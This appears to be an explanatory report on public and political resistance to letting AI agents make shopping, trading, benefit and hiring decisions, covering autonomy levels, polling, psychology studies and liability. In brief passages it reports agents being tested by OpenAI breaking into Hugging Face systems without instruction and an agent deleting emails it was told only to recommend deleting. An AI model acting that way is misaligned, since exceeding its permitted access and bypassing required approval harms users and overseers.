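# Resistance to handing economic decisions to AI agents: the arguments for slowing down and how they have fared

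## What does it mean to hand economic decisions to AI agents, and how can that be limited?

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as buying, trading or filing, with little human involvement at each step. Besides recommending running shoes, as a chatbot can, an agent can order and pay for them on the shop's website. During 2026, technology companies sold personal agents to a growing number of people, brokerages let agents access customer accounts, and employers and government offices used related systems to sort job applications and benefit cases. Some legislators, regulators and citizens want to restrict what such systems may do on their own.

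The dispute is about delegation, which means giving a system authority to make decisions that take effect without a person making them. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), describes delegation as transferring responsibility and accountability along with authority. In commerce, authority can be transferred without the other two, since a customer can give an agent authority to trade and still bear every loss.

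Official definitions of an agent differ on whether to include software that follows fixed rules, which could decide which programs a law covers. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), separates agents from traditional automation, which follows predefined rules. In the United States, the Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, in *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation* (2026), also counts systems that act "according to preestablished rules". A program that sells a stock whenever it falls five percent is an agent under Warner's definition but traditional automation under the CMA's. No person chooses each sale as it happens, so the long experience with rule-following software in markets and welfare offices is also evidence about agents, though imperfect.

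### Four degrees of delegation

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposed five levels for AI agents, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A simpler scale is enough for decisions about money and entitlements. It has four levels, based on what must happen before a decision takes effect: the system only advises, it proposes a decision and waits for a person to approve it, it acts alone within set limits, or it acts unsupervised.

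For someone buying sneakers, a system that advises lists shops and prices and leaves the rest to the buyer, while a system that proposes prepares the purchase up to the checkout. ChatGPT Wallet, a payment service that OpenAI launched on November 13, 2026, is of the second kind. The agent prepares the purchase, and the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). Meta's agent, Muse, can keep comparing products after the user has closed the app, but it also needs the user's approval for each purchase, even when the user has saved a payment method (GeekRadar, 2026, *Meta launches Muse in the UK*).

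A user can also let an agent act within set limits. The US brokerage Robinhood (2026) lets customers connect an agent to a virtual credit card, set a spending limit and choose whether to approve purchases by hand. One of its examples is an instruction to buy a new sneaker release in the customer's size whenever the price drops below $300. With manual approval off, the agent decides whether a purchase fits the customer's instruction, including whether the listing is for the right shoe and whether the seller looks honest.

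An unsupervised agent would go further and decide for itself that its owner needed shoes. It would have no spending cap, and the owner would find out from the card statement. None of the consumer products above works like that. The nearest commercial case is an agent that sells rather than buys. Named Luna, it chooses the stock and sets the prices at Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Bloomberg covered the shop in *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Andon Labs, the company behind the shop, also runs cafés on the premise that no human makes the decisions, though people still do the physical work. When one café needed a barista, Fortune (2026) reported, the lead agent advertised the job, screened resumes, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers.

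An AI system could have different degrees of authority over claims under SNAP, the US program that helps roughly 36 million people buy groceries. A system that advises might compare a family's stated income with other records and flag a mismatch for a caseworker. Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in technology that analyzes cases and flags potential problems, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. A system that proposes would draft the award or refusal for a caseworker to sign. A system that acts within limits might grant complete applications up to a certain monthly sum and send everything else, including every likely refusal, to a person. An unsupervised system would pay or refuse every claim without a caseworker's review.

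The two cases differ in who suffers from a mistake. The sneaker buyer chose the agent, set the limit and can delete the card. The family has no such control, because the state decides to delegate, yet the family goes without groceries if the system errs. The state's interests also differ somewhat from the family's. Under President Trump's tax and spending law, most states whose payment error rate is 6 percent or more will eventually have to cover part of the cost of benefits. The national rate in fiscal year 2025 was 10.62 percent, so states have a strong reason to buy software that cuts errors. Kevin Thompson, a finance executive whom Blake interviewed, warned that stricter verification could also save states money by keeping out people who qualify.

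In practice the degrees overlap. A caseworker who signs forty drafts an hour without reading them has let the system decide, even if the decision is officially the caseworker's. Feng and colleagues list this kind of rubber-stamping as an open problem. They also list the subtler problem that an agent required to ask before "consequential" actions must itself judge which actions those are. Products can also move from one degree to another. OpenAI has said that it expects users, over time, to delegate purchases entirely by setting spending limits, categories or time periods in advance, which would take ChatGPT Wallet from proposing purchases to making them within limits.

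### What people and firms already delegate

Shopping is the newest and most visible area. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Dots had previously required a $100 plan. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* (Miczulski) describes how several US brokerages now let customers' agents place orders, with varying levels of approval built in.

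Firms have delegated economic decisions for longer. The CMA calls the use of algorithms in pricing "already widespread". Lenders have let scoring software decide routine credit applications since well before language models existed. In hiring, employers use agents to score and reject resumes before any person reads them, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026).

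Public bodies and insurers are more guarded about how much they have handed to AI. US states run unemployment claims and permits through AI, according to PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026). In July 2026, officials at the federal Department of Veterans Affairs insisted that AI would not replace the people who process claims, while a member of Congress passed on staff complaints about incorrect output (Robles, 2026, *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). Health insurers use software in prior authorization, the requirement that an insurer approve a treatment before it will pay. In all of these settings, it is hard to tell from outside whether the software advises staff or in effect decides.

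An AI agent may click through fifty web pages without help and still have to stop before it spends anything. For economic decisions, having to stop there matters more than how many steps the agent completes alone. Estimates of how independent today's agents are can therefore differ without contradicting each other. The AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agents, places those that operate a web browser at the top two of five autonomy levels. It places business agents at the lowest two levels while staff are designing them and at the third to fifth once they are in use. In March 2026, however, the CMA described most deployments as "relatively bounded and cautious", with frequent hand-offs to people.

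### The forms a limit can take

Proposals to restrict agents come in seven main forms. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, by how much each restricts agents on paper.

| Limit | Who has to act | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The business or agency that uses the system | Tell the people affected that a system took part |
| Liability | Whoever the law names: user, business or developer | Pay for harm that the agent causes |
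| Registration | The developer or operator | Enter the agent on an official list, usually after meeting conditions |
| Spending or position cap | Whoever funds the agent or carries out its orders | Block purchases above a set sum, or market holdings above a set size |
| Human approval | The user, business or agency | Have a person review and accept each decision before it takes effect |
| Moratorium on a use of AI | Everyone who would use AI for that purpose | Stop for a fixed period |
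| Ban | Everyone who would use AI for that purpose | Stop for good |

Disclosure and liability rules still let the agent act. Three US states now require companies to disclose AI's role in layoffs, Giella reports. Under official UK guidance, as summarized by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), businesses should tell customers when they use an AI agent, particularly where its use might surprise them. Under the same guidance, a business is responsible for any illegal act by an agent it uses (CMA, 2026), just as it would be for an employee's conduct, even if another company built or supplied the agent (Lewis Silkin, 2026).

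Registration can be a formality or something close to a license. Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would have the Federal Trade Commission keep a registry of trusted agents. Feng and colleagues propose a more demanding version, the autonomy certificate. A developer would give an outside body a working agent and a written case that it never acts above a stated level of autonomy. The body would run its own tests and certify that level as a maximum. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent got new tools or was used in a new setting. To find the level, testers would first run the agent alone, then gradually add human help until it passed, and grade it by the least help it needed. But a clumsy agent also needs help, so the test doesn't separate what an agent is built to do alone from what it is able to do.

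A $300 cap limits the loss from any one bad purchase even if nobody is watching, while human approval can stop a bad purchase of any size, but only if the person checks it. The order in the table is only approximate because a low cap may protect people better than an approval step that everyone clicks through, and the prospect of heavy damages may restrain a company more than either. The word "moratorium" is also ambiguous, since politicians also use it for a temporary ban on *laws* about AI, which would leave agents freer.

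Companies also set limits on agents. Meta and OpenAI chose to make their shopping agents wait for approval, and Robinhood lets customers set the cap. Some businesses that agents buy from have gone further. Amazon moved to block Muse from shopping on its site almost as soon as it appeared, and in November 2026 United Airlines announced restrictions on agents, Steele reports. Companies can act faster than legislators, but they can also drop these limits when their interests change. A retailer that blocks another firm's agent may be trying to keep its hold on customers as much as to protect them.

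### Slowing deployment and slowing development

All of these limits concern deployment, meaning the use of AI systems for actual decisions. Deployment and development, the building of more capable systems, can each slow down without the other. For example, Amazon's block did not change Meta's models, and a halt to training new models would not stop Luna from pricing tote bags.

Feng and colleagues give the best argument for separating an agent's autonomy from its capability. They argue that an agent's designers choose how much it does alone, whatever its abilities. They imagine one agent with a fixed model, tools and task, which is to produce a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and describe it at each of their five levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, the agent suggests search terms while the user does the research. At the highest, it writes the whole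 report, and the user can only read the logs or press an emergency off-switch. Autonomy can therefore be low in a very capable agent and high in a simple one, such as an agent that only does sums but runs all day unsupervised.

Development and deployment are not completely separate, because development makes deployment cheaper. A month before the wider release of Dots, the head of OpenAI's consumer business told *Fortune* that offering them to a mass audience would take a breakthrough in computing efficiency. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Sol, which by the company's own measure costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks, and the $20 subscribers got their agents. Progress in the laboratory therefore keeps adding to the pressure on anyone who wants to slow the spread of agents. Even so, better software does not settle whether a welfare office should let software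 refuse a claim.

### What counts as a track record

Arguments for limits contain predictions that people can compare with events after some years. An argument's track record depends on whether the predicted harm came, whether the limit held, and whether the limit did more good than harm. A limit holds if it stays in force and people cannot easily get around it. United's policy, for example, also covers agents that come through travel agencies and aggregators, an obvious alternative for an agent shut out of the airline's own site.

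The checks can give different results for the same case. Suppose critics warn that shopping agents will buy the wrong things, and a country responds by requiring a fingerprint for every purchase. Every company complies, but shoppers press their thumbs to the screen without reading, and the wrong parcels keep arriving. The critics were right and companies followed the rule, but it prevented no mistakes and added a few seconds to each purchase.

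If instead few wrong parcels arrive, the agents may have been reliable all along, or the fingerprint step may have made shoppers check their purchases. Only a comparison can show which, for instance with a country that has no such rule, or with a count of the purchases that shoppers turned down at the last step. Many disputes over past limits come down to the lack of such a comparison. Weighing good against harm is also difficult because the two may fall on different people. Human review of every benefit refusal could spare some families a wrongful refusal but make all the others wait longer for their money.

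A limit on AI can also change the evidence that AI is displacing workers. Employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025, according to figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas that Giella reports. Because these figures are based on the reasons employers give, a law requiring employers to say when AI is a reason for job cuts could raise the count even if AI displaced no more workers than the year before.

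## How strong is public opposition, and who holds it?

Most US adults (64 percent) thought AI was developing too quickly in September 2026, while 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly and about a quarter were content with the pace, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The figures come from a poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, which interviewed 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel from September 24 to 28. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports, and about as many gave the same rating to protecting workers. People rated each goal separately, so these figures don't show that they would put human control first.

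*Will AI harm humans?*, a CBS News poll from the same month, reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and that they worry mostly about models acting on their own to harm people.

Majorities for caution are larger when pollsters offer a choice between speed and care. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reported that in May 2025, 77 percent of Americans preferred that companies take their time over AI and get it right at the first attempt, even at the cost of later breakthroughs. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025), for Fox News, reported that in December, eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach to rapid advances that would keep the US ahead of countries like China. Both questions mentioned a drawback of going slowly, which makes the answers more credible. But few people would tell a pollster they oppose getting things right,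 so the wording of the first question favors the slower option. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of US adults favored an immediate pause in development until AI is proven safe.

All of these questions are about the development of AI, and someone who answers "too fast" to every one could still be willing to let an agent buy their groceries.

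### Young and old, left and right

Majorities in both parties are concerned about AI, but the concern is more common among Democrats. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July, found a similar gap on regulation, with 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans saying the government had done too little.

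Republicans have recently overtaken Democrats in their confidence in AI to act in the public interest. In late 2024, 56 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans had such confidence. By August 2026, 44 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans did, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. Such a quick reversal suggests that some people take their view of AI from their party, or from who is in the White House. The parties were much closer on strict regulation, which 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans supported.

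Young adults tend to worry more about AI than older adults, but they are also more willing to use agents. Fortune reports that adults under 30 worry more about AI's pace than those over 60. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 47 percent of 18-to-29-year-olds say AI does more harm than good, compared with 39 percent of all adults. Yet in Australia, 38 percent of people under 30 would consider a personal agent, compared with 12 percent of those over 55, according to Laguilles (2026) in *Australians wary of personal AI agents, survey finds*. Fear for jobs probably explains part of the contrast between young people's worry about AI in general and their willingness to delegate to it.

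### Answers about particular decisions

When the question is about a specific decision, opposition depends on how much authority the system would have. Rutgers researchers surveyed 5,154 US adults online in July 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI decide alone who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or which patients go first for a procedure. About half (45 to 54 percent, depending on the decision) wanted AI kept out entirely. Many of the rest would let AI assist, including 34 percent who would accept its help with hiring as long as a person decided. The researchers weighted the sample to match the population, but it was not random, so differences of a few points mean little. The gap between the share who would let AI decide alone and the share who would let it assist is too large to put down to the sampling.

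With money, too, people seem more willing to take advice from AI than to give it control. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a survey of 1,082 US citizens in April, found 39 percent in favor of allowing public AI tools to offer investment and financial advice and 34 percent against. Thirty-five percent expected to do worse than a chatbot at picking stocks, and only 16 percent expected to do better. In a March poll by CBS News and YouGov, Americans were comfortable with AI proofreading or searching online, but less comfortable with it doing their taxes or handling their finances (CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026)). *Consumers want AI to help them shop* (Sandle, 2026) reports that European consumers accept shopping advice from AI, but most are not ready to give an agent control of their money.

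The market research firm Conjointly asked the most detailed questions about agents, in an October 2026 survey of 1,442 Australian adults. It listed ten everyday tasks and asked which they would let an agent do without checking with them first. A quarter would let it add items to a shopping list, 19 percent would let it negotiate a lower bill, 8 percent would let it book flights or holidays, and 7 percent would let it make a purchase. Half would allow none of the ten. Conjointly also asked 1,385 Americans the same questions, and 40 percent would allow none, Laguilles reports.

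Small changes in wording shift these numbers a lot. In August 2026 the marketing agency Croud announced that 69 percent of Americans were "open" to AI purchasing on their behalf (MediaPost, *69% Of Americans Open To AI Purchasing On Their Behalf*, 2026). SEON, which sells fraud-prevention software, asked 2,026 US adults about an agent using their card details to complete a purchase they had requested, and 50 percent were uncomfortable (Bacudo, *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk*, 2026). The consultancy Accenture found that one consumer in ten trusted agents to complete transactions without approval, which *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent* (Hale, 2026) presents as a sign of rising trust. These firms sampled different people, and each got a result that suits its business. Their figures are still compatible, because a person can be open to AI purchasing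 in general, uncomfortable with an agent using their card, and unwilling to trust it to buy things without approval.

Answers are most lopsided on questions about work. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March, found that 80 percent would be unwilling to take a job where an AI program directly supervised them and set their tasks and schedule, while 15 percent would be willing. There is less evidence on public benefits. Annenberg's closest question, from its February and March wave, asked how AI would affect how well government services work over the next ten years. Thirty-one percent expected a negative effect and 24 percent a positive one, while many others expected both equally or were unsure. These answers are mild compared with those on hiring and loans, perhaps because people asked about "government services" are as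 likely to think of renewing a passport as of being refused food benefits.

Of the four degrees of delegation, most people accept a system that advises, many accept one that proposes an action and waits for approval, and very few want one that acts alone on anything important. General polls about the pace of AI understate resistance to systems that act alone and overstate resistance to those that only advise.

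### Why people refuse machines the final say

Psychologists have studied such attitudes in experiments with money at stake. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people play admissions officers and use application data to predict how well MBA students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Each participant first saw how well the model performed, how well they performed themselves, both, or neither. They then chose whether to base their bonus on the model's next predictions or their own.

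About two-thirds of participants who had not seen the model at work chose it, compared with only about a quarter of those who had. Yet human predictions in these experiments had 15 to 29 percent more error than the model's. Seeing the model make mistakes made people less willing to use it, but seeing their own larger mistakes did not deter them from relying on their own judgment.

The same three researchers later reported a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). Participants predicted students' percentile scores on a math test and could use a model that they were told was off by 17.5 points on average. About a third chose to use it when they couldn't change its predictions, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust each one by up to ten points. In a second experiment, letting people move a prediction by only two points raised the share from just under half to about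 two-thirds. Two points is small compared with an average error of 17.5, so people probably valued the control itself.

Quinnipiac asked people whether they would want AI, a human or both to read medical scans if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human. Eighty-one percent still wanted both, 14 percent only the human and 3 percent only the AI. Similarly, a confirmation button in a shopping agent may make customers comfortable whether or not it catches any mistakes, which gives companies a commercial reason to include one.

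Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reached what looks like the opposite result in *Algorithm Appreciation*. Participants guessed a quantity, such as a person's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their guess. All of them got the same advice, but some believed it came from an algorithm and others from people. The researchers measured how far each person moved toward it:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final guess} - \text{first guess}}{\text{advice} - \text{first guess}}$$

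On average, participants moved their estimates 45% of the way toward advice they were told came from an algorithm, and 30% of the way toward advice they were told came from other people. At 45%, someone who first guessed 150 pounds and then heard 170 would settle on 159. The preference for the algorithm shrank when participants had to choose between its estimate and their own. National security professionals gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, which made their estimates less accurate.

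Despite their titles, both sets of findings are consistent with people starting out fairly trusting of algorithms and losing that trust after seeing them make mistakes. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail, and neither had the two-thirds of Dietvorst's participants who were willing to bet on the model. If people respond to AI agents the same way, a few well-publicized mistakes could turn opinion against agents even where they outperform people.

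People also object to machine decisions for reasons other than accuracy. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies in which people judged medical, legal, military and driving decisions made by humans or machines. Participants disliked machines making these decisions even when the outcome was good, and Bigman and Gray traced this to a belief that machines can't fully think or feel. Limiting the machine to advice made it more acceptable, but none of their remedies removed the aversion completely. Refusing someone parole or a place in the queue for surgery is closer to these cases than ordering sneakers is, and a better model won't necessarily satisfy people who object for this reason.

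In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid participants according to the die rolls they reported. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could instead have a machine report the rolls and give it a vague goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, more than 80 percent cheated, without having to tell the machine to lie. This is a reason to be wary of agents even if they are competent, because an employer or insurer who would not cheat someone in person might set a goal that leads a machine to do it.

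### Ten million agents in six weeks

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, on September 8, 2026 (Meta's *Introducing Muse*, 2026). Within a month and a half, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts (CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). They also spent money through it. According to Osmonbekov's *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (2026), demand was so high that Zuckerberg had to get the payments company Stripe to raise credit limits. This might suggest that the opposition is shallow, and that people tell pollsters one thing and do another as soon as a useful product comes along.

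So far, Muse's take-up doesn't contradict Conjointly's US survey, in which 32 percent said they would consider using a personal agent. Muse's ten million accounts equal about 3 percent of the roughly 300 million adults in the US and Canada, so it could grow almost tenfold before exceeding the survey's figure. The number of accounts also overstates use. A few weeks after the launch, a little over 3 million people were giving Muse at least one prompt a week, according to internal data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. Zuckerberg later said that about 25 percent of those who had set it up used it daily, according to Сизов (2026) in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*.

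Large numbers of Australians and Americans rejected AI agents that buy without asking. Muse waits for approval, so its success is almost no evidence of whether people would accept such agents. A better test would be how many Robinhood customers switch off manual approval, or how many people preset a budget once ChatGPT Wallet offers that option.

Most frequent users of AI still want more regulation of it. Among those who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, 63 percent told Annenberg that the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 71 percent of non-users. Rutgers found that 48 percent of daily users were worried about AI. People can consistently use AI and want rules for it, just as drivers can support speed limits. Much of the opposition also concerns decisions that other people delegate, so someone who lets Muse order dinner may still object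 to a bank letting software turn down their mortgage.

Annenberg's data allow a more direct check, because 1,241 people answered in both the spring and the summer. If their opinions were shallow, their answers would change a lot between surveys. The correlation between people's two answers about AI's expected impact on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean a perfect match in relative position and 0 no relationship. The correlation for how often they used AI was 0.66, so their opinions were about as steady as their reports of their own behavior.

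Some evidence suggests that opinion could still shift. Rutgers asked people to judge 12 statements about AI as accurate or inaccurate, and the average score was 48 percent, about what random guessing would produce. The partisan reversal on confidence in AI also suggests that views shift with politics. Among heavy users, 29 percent expect AI's impact on the country to be negative, compared with 54 percent of non-users. If using AI causes that difference, opinion will soften as agents spread, but optimists may simply use AI more. The opposition seems real and fairly stable, though it is poorly informed about the technology and largely untested by experience with agents that spend money without asking.

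### Who presses for limits, and what they stand to gain

| Group | What it tends to want | What it stands to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Unions | A human decision on hiring, discipline and firing | Members' jobs, and more say over how employers manage |
| Consumer groups | Liability, disclosure and limits on the use of personal data | Protection for shoppers, and influence and donations for themselves |
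| State attorneys general | Freedom to enforce state law against AI firms | Powers, settlements and a public profile |
| Banks | Clear rules on who pays when an agent's payment goes wrong | Smaller fraud losses, and cheaper lending if their own software may decide |
| AI companies | Mostly freedom to release agents, and one national rulebook | Fees and subscriptions, and rules that burden rivals more |
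| Democrats | More regulation, especially over jobs and data centers | Votes from worried workers |
| Republicans | Divided between rapid growth and protecting workers and families | Investment and a lead over China, or votes from their own skeptics |

Every group in this debate has mixed motives, but self-interest doesn't make an argument wrong. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) circulated a memo of polls unfavorable to AI, including Quinnipiac's finding on AI bosses. Senator Markey's office has published an agenda that targets automated decisions on hiring, scheduling, discipline and firing. In 2025, 40 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress not to block state AI laws, which could also have limited their own powers.

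On the other side, Osmonbekov reports that Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when its agent, Muse, helps them complete a sale. Zuckerberg expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's existing apps (Bell, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*). A rule that slowed every purchase would reduce that income. But some leaders of frontier AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, Fortune reports, while President Trump has pushed back because of competition with China. Both sides have also received political funding. Leading the Future, a political fund that favors light regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who support AI safeguards.

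### Why a majority can fail to produce a law

In 2025, California's legislature passed a union-backed bill, nicknamed the No Robo Bosses Act, that would have barred employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it in October as too broad, after business groups had opposed it. Quinnipiac's later poll suggests that most voters shared the bill's aim.

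One explanation is salience, meaning how much an issue counts when people vote. People can tell a pollster that human control is "extremely important" without giving anything up. According to Blue Rose Research (2026), only one American in four feels confident about their financial future, and most find life less affordable than a year ago. A voter who can't pay the rent and also dislikes AI loan officers will probably vote on the rent. Opposition grows faster when the harms are visible and local. In the roughly four months between Annenberg's two survey waves, opposition to new data centers nearby rose from 49 to 61 percent, while the share who said the government had regulated AI too little went from 65 to 68 percent, a change within the margin of error.

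Politicians seem to have noticed voters' concerns about AI. PYMNTS's *Democrats Roll Out Wave of AI Bills as Voter Concerns Mount* (2026) describes bills and proposals on weapons, data centers, copyright and taxes on AI companies. None of those it lists would limit what an agent may buy or software's power to refuse a loan. As of June 2026, many were also unlikely to become law, with Republicans in control of Congress and the White House.

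Lobbying adds to the problem because the gains from delegation are concentrated and the losses are spread out. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group with a lot at stake will organize, while a large group whose members each have little at stake mostly won't. If Muse earned $300 a year from each of ten million users, Meta would have $3 billion a year to defend, but a shopper who received the wrong parcel would only have to return it. Olson's argument fits shopping better than welfare, where a wrongly refused family loses a great deal. However, those families have little money or time for lobbying.

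The majority also hasn't settled on what it wants. Balara reports that Fox News found little agreement on who should regulate AI. When Annenberg asked in the spring whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, 52 percent chose the federal government, 15 percent chose the states, and a third were not sure. Disclosure is the exception, with 76 percent in the Rutgers survey wanting employers to disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants and fewer than 6 percent disagreeing. Disclosure is also the weakest of the seven limits and the easiest for businesses to accept, so legislators can satisfy a large majority with a rule that still lets software make the decisions.

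Neither party has much public trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither. A party that passes a strict law therefore can't count on much credit for it. People also doubt the government. When CBS News and YouGov asked 2,064 adults in May whether US policy would make sure that AI is used appropriately, 67 percent said it probably or certainly would not (CBS News (2026)). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) tracks opinion in more than 30 countries, and Americans had the lowest trust in their own government to regulate AI of any public surveyed, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s annual AI report finds a widening gap* (2026). Many Americans who want stricter rules thus expect them to fail, which gives them less reason to fight for any particular bill.

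## Who is responsible when an agent loses its user's money?

By September 2026, about 200,000 Robinhood customers had opened accounts for AI agents to trade in, and the trades in those accounts had passed $1.6 billion, according to company figures reported by the comparison site Finder. The Information reports that there were about 70,000 such accounts in early July. The September total is less than one percent of Robinhood's 27.7 million customers. Under Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, customers "assume all risk for trades executed by AI agents".

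Critics see a gap in accountability. A client can sue a human broker who carelessly sells the wrong shares, and a regulator can fine the broker or end their career. Neither threat works on an AI agent, because it is software. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) point out in *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief, that an agent is not a legal person and has no assets to pay a judgment. The company that built the agent and the platform it trades on could pay, but both disclaim responsibility for what it does, so the loss stays with the user, who can't see how the agent reaches its decisions. Because someone else pays for the errors, the companies that could make agents more reliable have less reason to do so. Supporters of limits conclude that people should not hand over decisions about money until somebody besides the user is accountable for mistakes.

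Fraud law has a similar gap because it usually depends on intent. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without human instruction. The lawyer Joseph Hall later asked, in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, what could substitute for intent if no person is behind a financial crime.

### One misread instruction

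Suppose a customer holds $10,000 of chip stocks in an account managed by an AI agent and tells the agent to cut them *by* 20 percent. The agent cuts them *to* 20 percent, so it sells $8,000 of shares instead of $2,000. By the time the customer notices, the price has risen 10 percent. Buying back the $6,000 of shares sold by mistake now costs $6,600, so the error has cost the customer $600. If the price had fallen 10 percent instead, the customer would have been $600 better off and would probably not have complained.

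Robinhood has some protections against this. The agent can trade only in its own account, and Robinhood notifies the customer of every trade. Agents that customers set up inside Robinhood's app ask for approval by default. Customers with outside agents, such as Claude or ChatGPT, can also require approval, but Finder reports that this option has not yet reached everyone. Telling the agent itself to ask first is less safe. Genasci Smith and colleagues cite a security researcher at Meta who reported that her agent deleted emails after she told it to recommend deletions and wait for her approval.

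The customer would probably complain to the broker first. Robinhood's support team can compare what a customer asked for with what the agent did, so the misreading should be easy to prove. Getting the money back is harder. In May 2026, Robinhood announced that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents, and its terms exclude responsibility for losses the agents cause. The customer might still recover the money, because US securities law voids any contract clause that waives a broker's duties under it. But the customer would first have to show that Robinhood had a duty to catch the order. The SEC's main conduct rule for brokers who serve small investors, Regulation Best Interest, covers recommendations, and Robinhood made none. It carried out a valid order from an agent that the customer had connected. An arbitrator would probably hear the claim, because customers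 agree to arbitration in Robinhood's *Brokerage Application Agreement*.

Recovering the money from the developer is no easier. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood 2026), a report for Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative, surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. All four made the user bear the risk of relying on the output, through accuracy warnings, advice disclaimers and caps on liability, and none accepted a duty of loyalty or care. The user could claim negligence instead, but US courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses, and a lawyer would cost more than $600.

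So the customer pays, which isn't obviously unjust, since the customer chose the agent, decided how much money to give it and could have traded by hand. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing losses on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. Here the customer can most cheaply limit the size of a loss, by putting less in the account, while the developer can most cheaply make the agent misread instructions less often. It might be sensible for the developer to pay when an agent departs from a clear instruction, such as "cut by 20 percent", and for the customer to pay when the agent follows an instruction that turns out badly. But many real disputes would be about unclear instructions, such as "sell if things look bad".

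The accountability argument is accurate about today's contracts, although no court has tested most of them. It supports a liability rule more strongly than a ban. Companies can also accept more responsibility if customers insist on it. Greenwood notes that sellers of legal software often agree to act as a law firm's confidential agent, because lawyers might otherwise lose attorney-client privilege by using the product.

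### The letter to the SEC

On June 23, 2026, Representatives Bill Foster and Brad Sherman and other Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee wrote to Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US brokers. Their letter repeats Robinhood's disclaimer almost word for word, without naming the company (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026). The members argued that such disclaimers leave it unclear whether the broker, the developer or the investor is legally responsible. They also complained that AI firms have operated largely outside securities regulation even though their systems make investment decisions for the public.

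They asked 13 questions and wanted answers by July 31. The most important for the chip-stock customer is whether the customer's choice of a third-party agent relieves the broker of any of its usual duties, such as supervision and acting in the customer's best interest. The members also asked when an agent's developer must register as a broker or investment adviser, and what liability the developer bears. They asked whether the SEC had required or recommended logs, approval of trades, or limits on funding, positions and order sizes. Other questions covered false or manipulated information, the danger that similar agents would all trade the same way at once, and whether the SEC needs new powers from Congress.

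*Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a 2026 post on the blog elmerdata.ai, found no public reply from the SEC to the letter by August 13, and none seems to have appeared since. The SEC may have replied privately. The letter came from members of the minority party, who had no power to compel a response, and agencies often answer such letters late or not at all.

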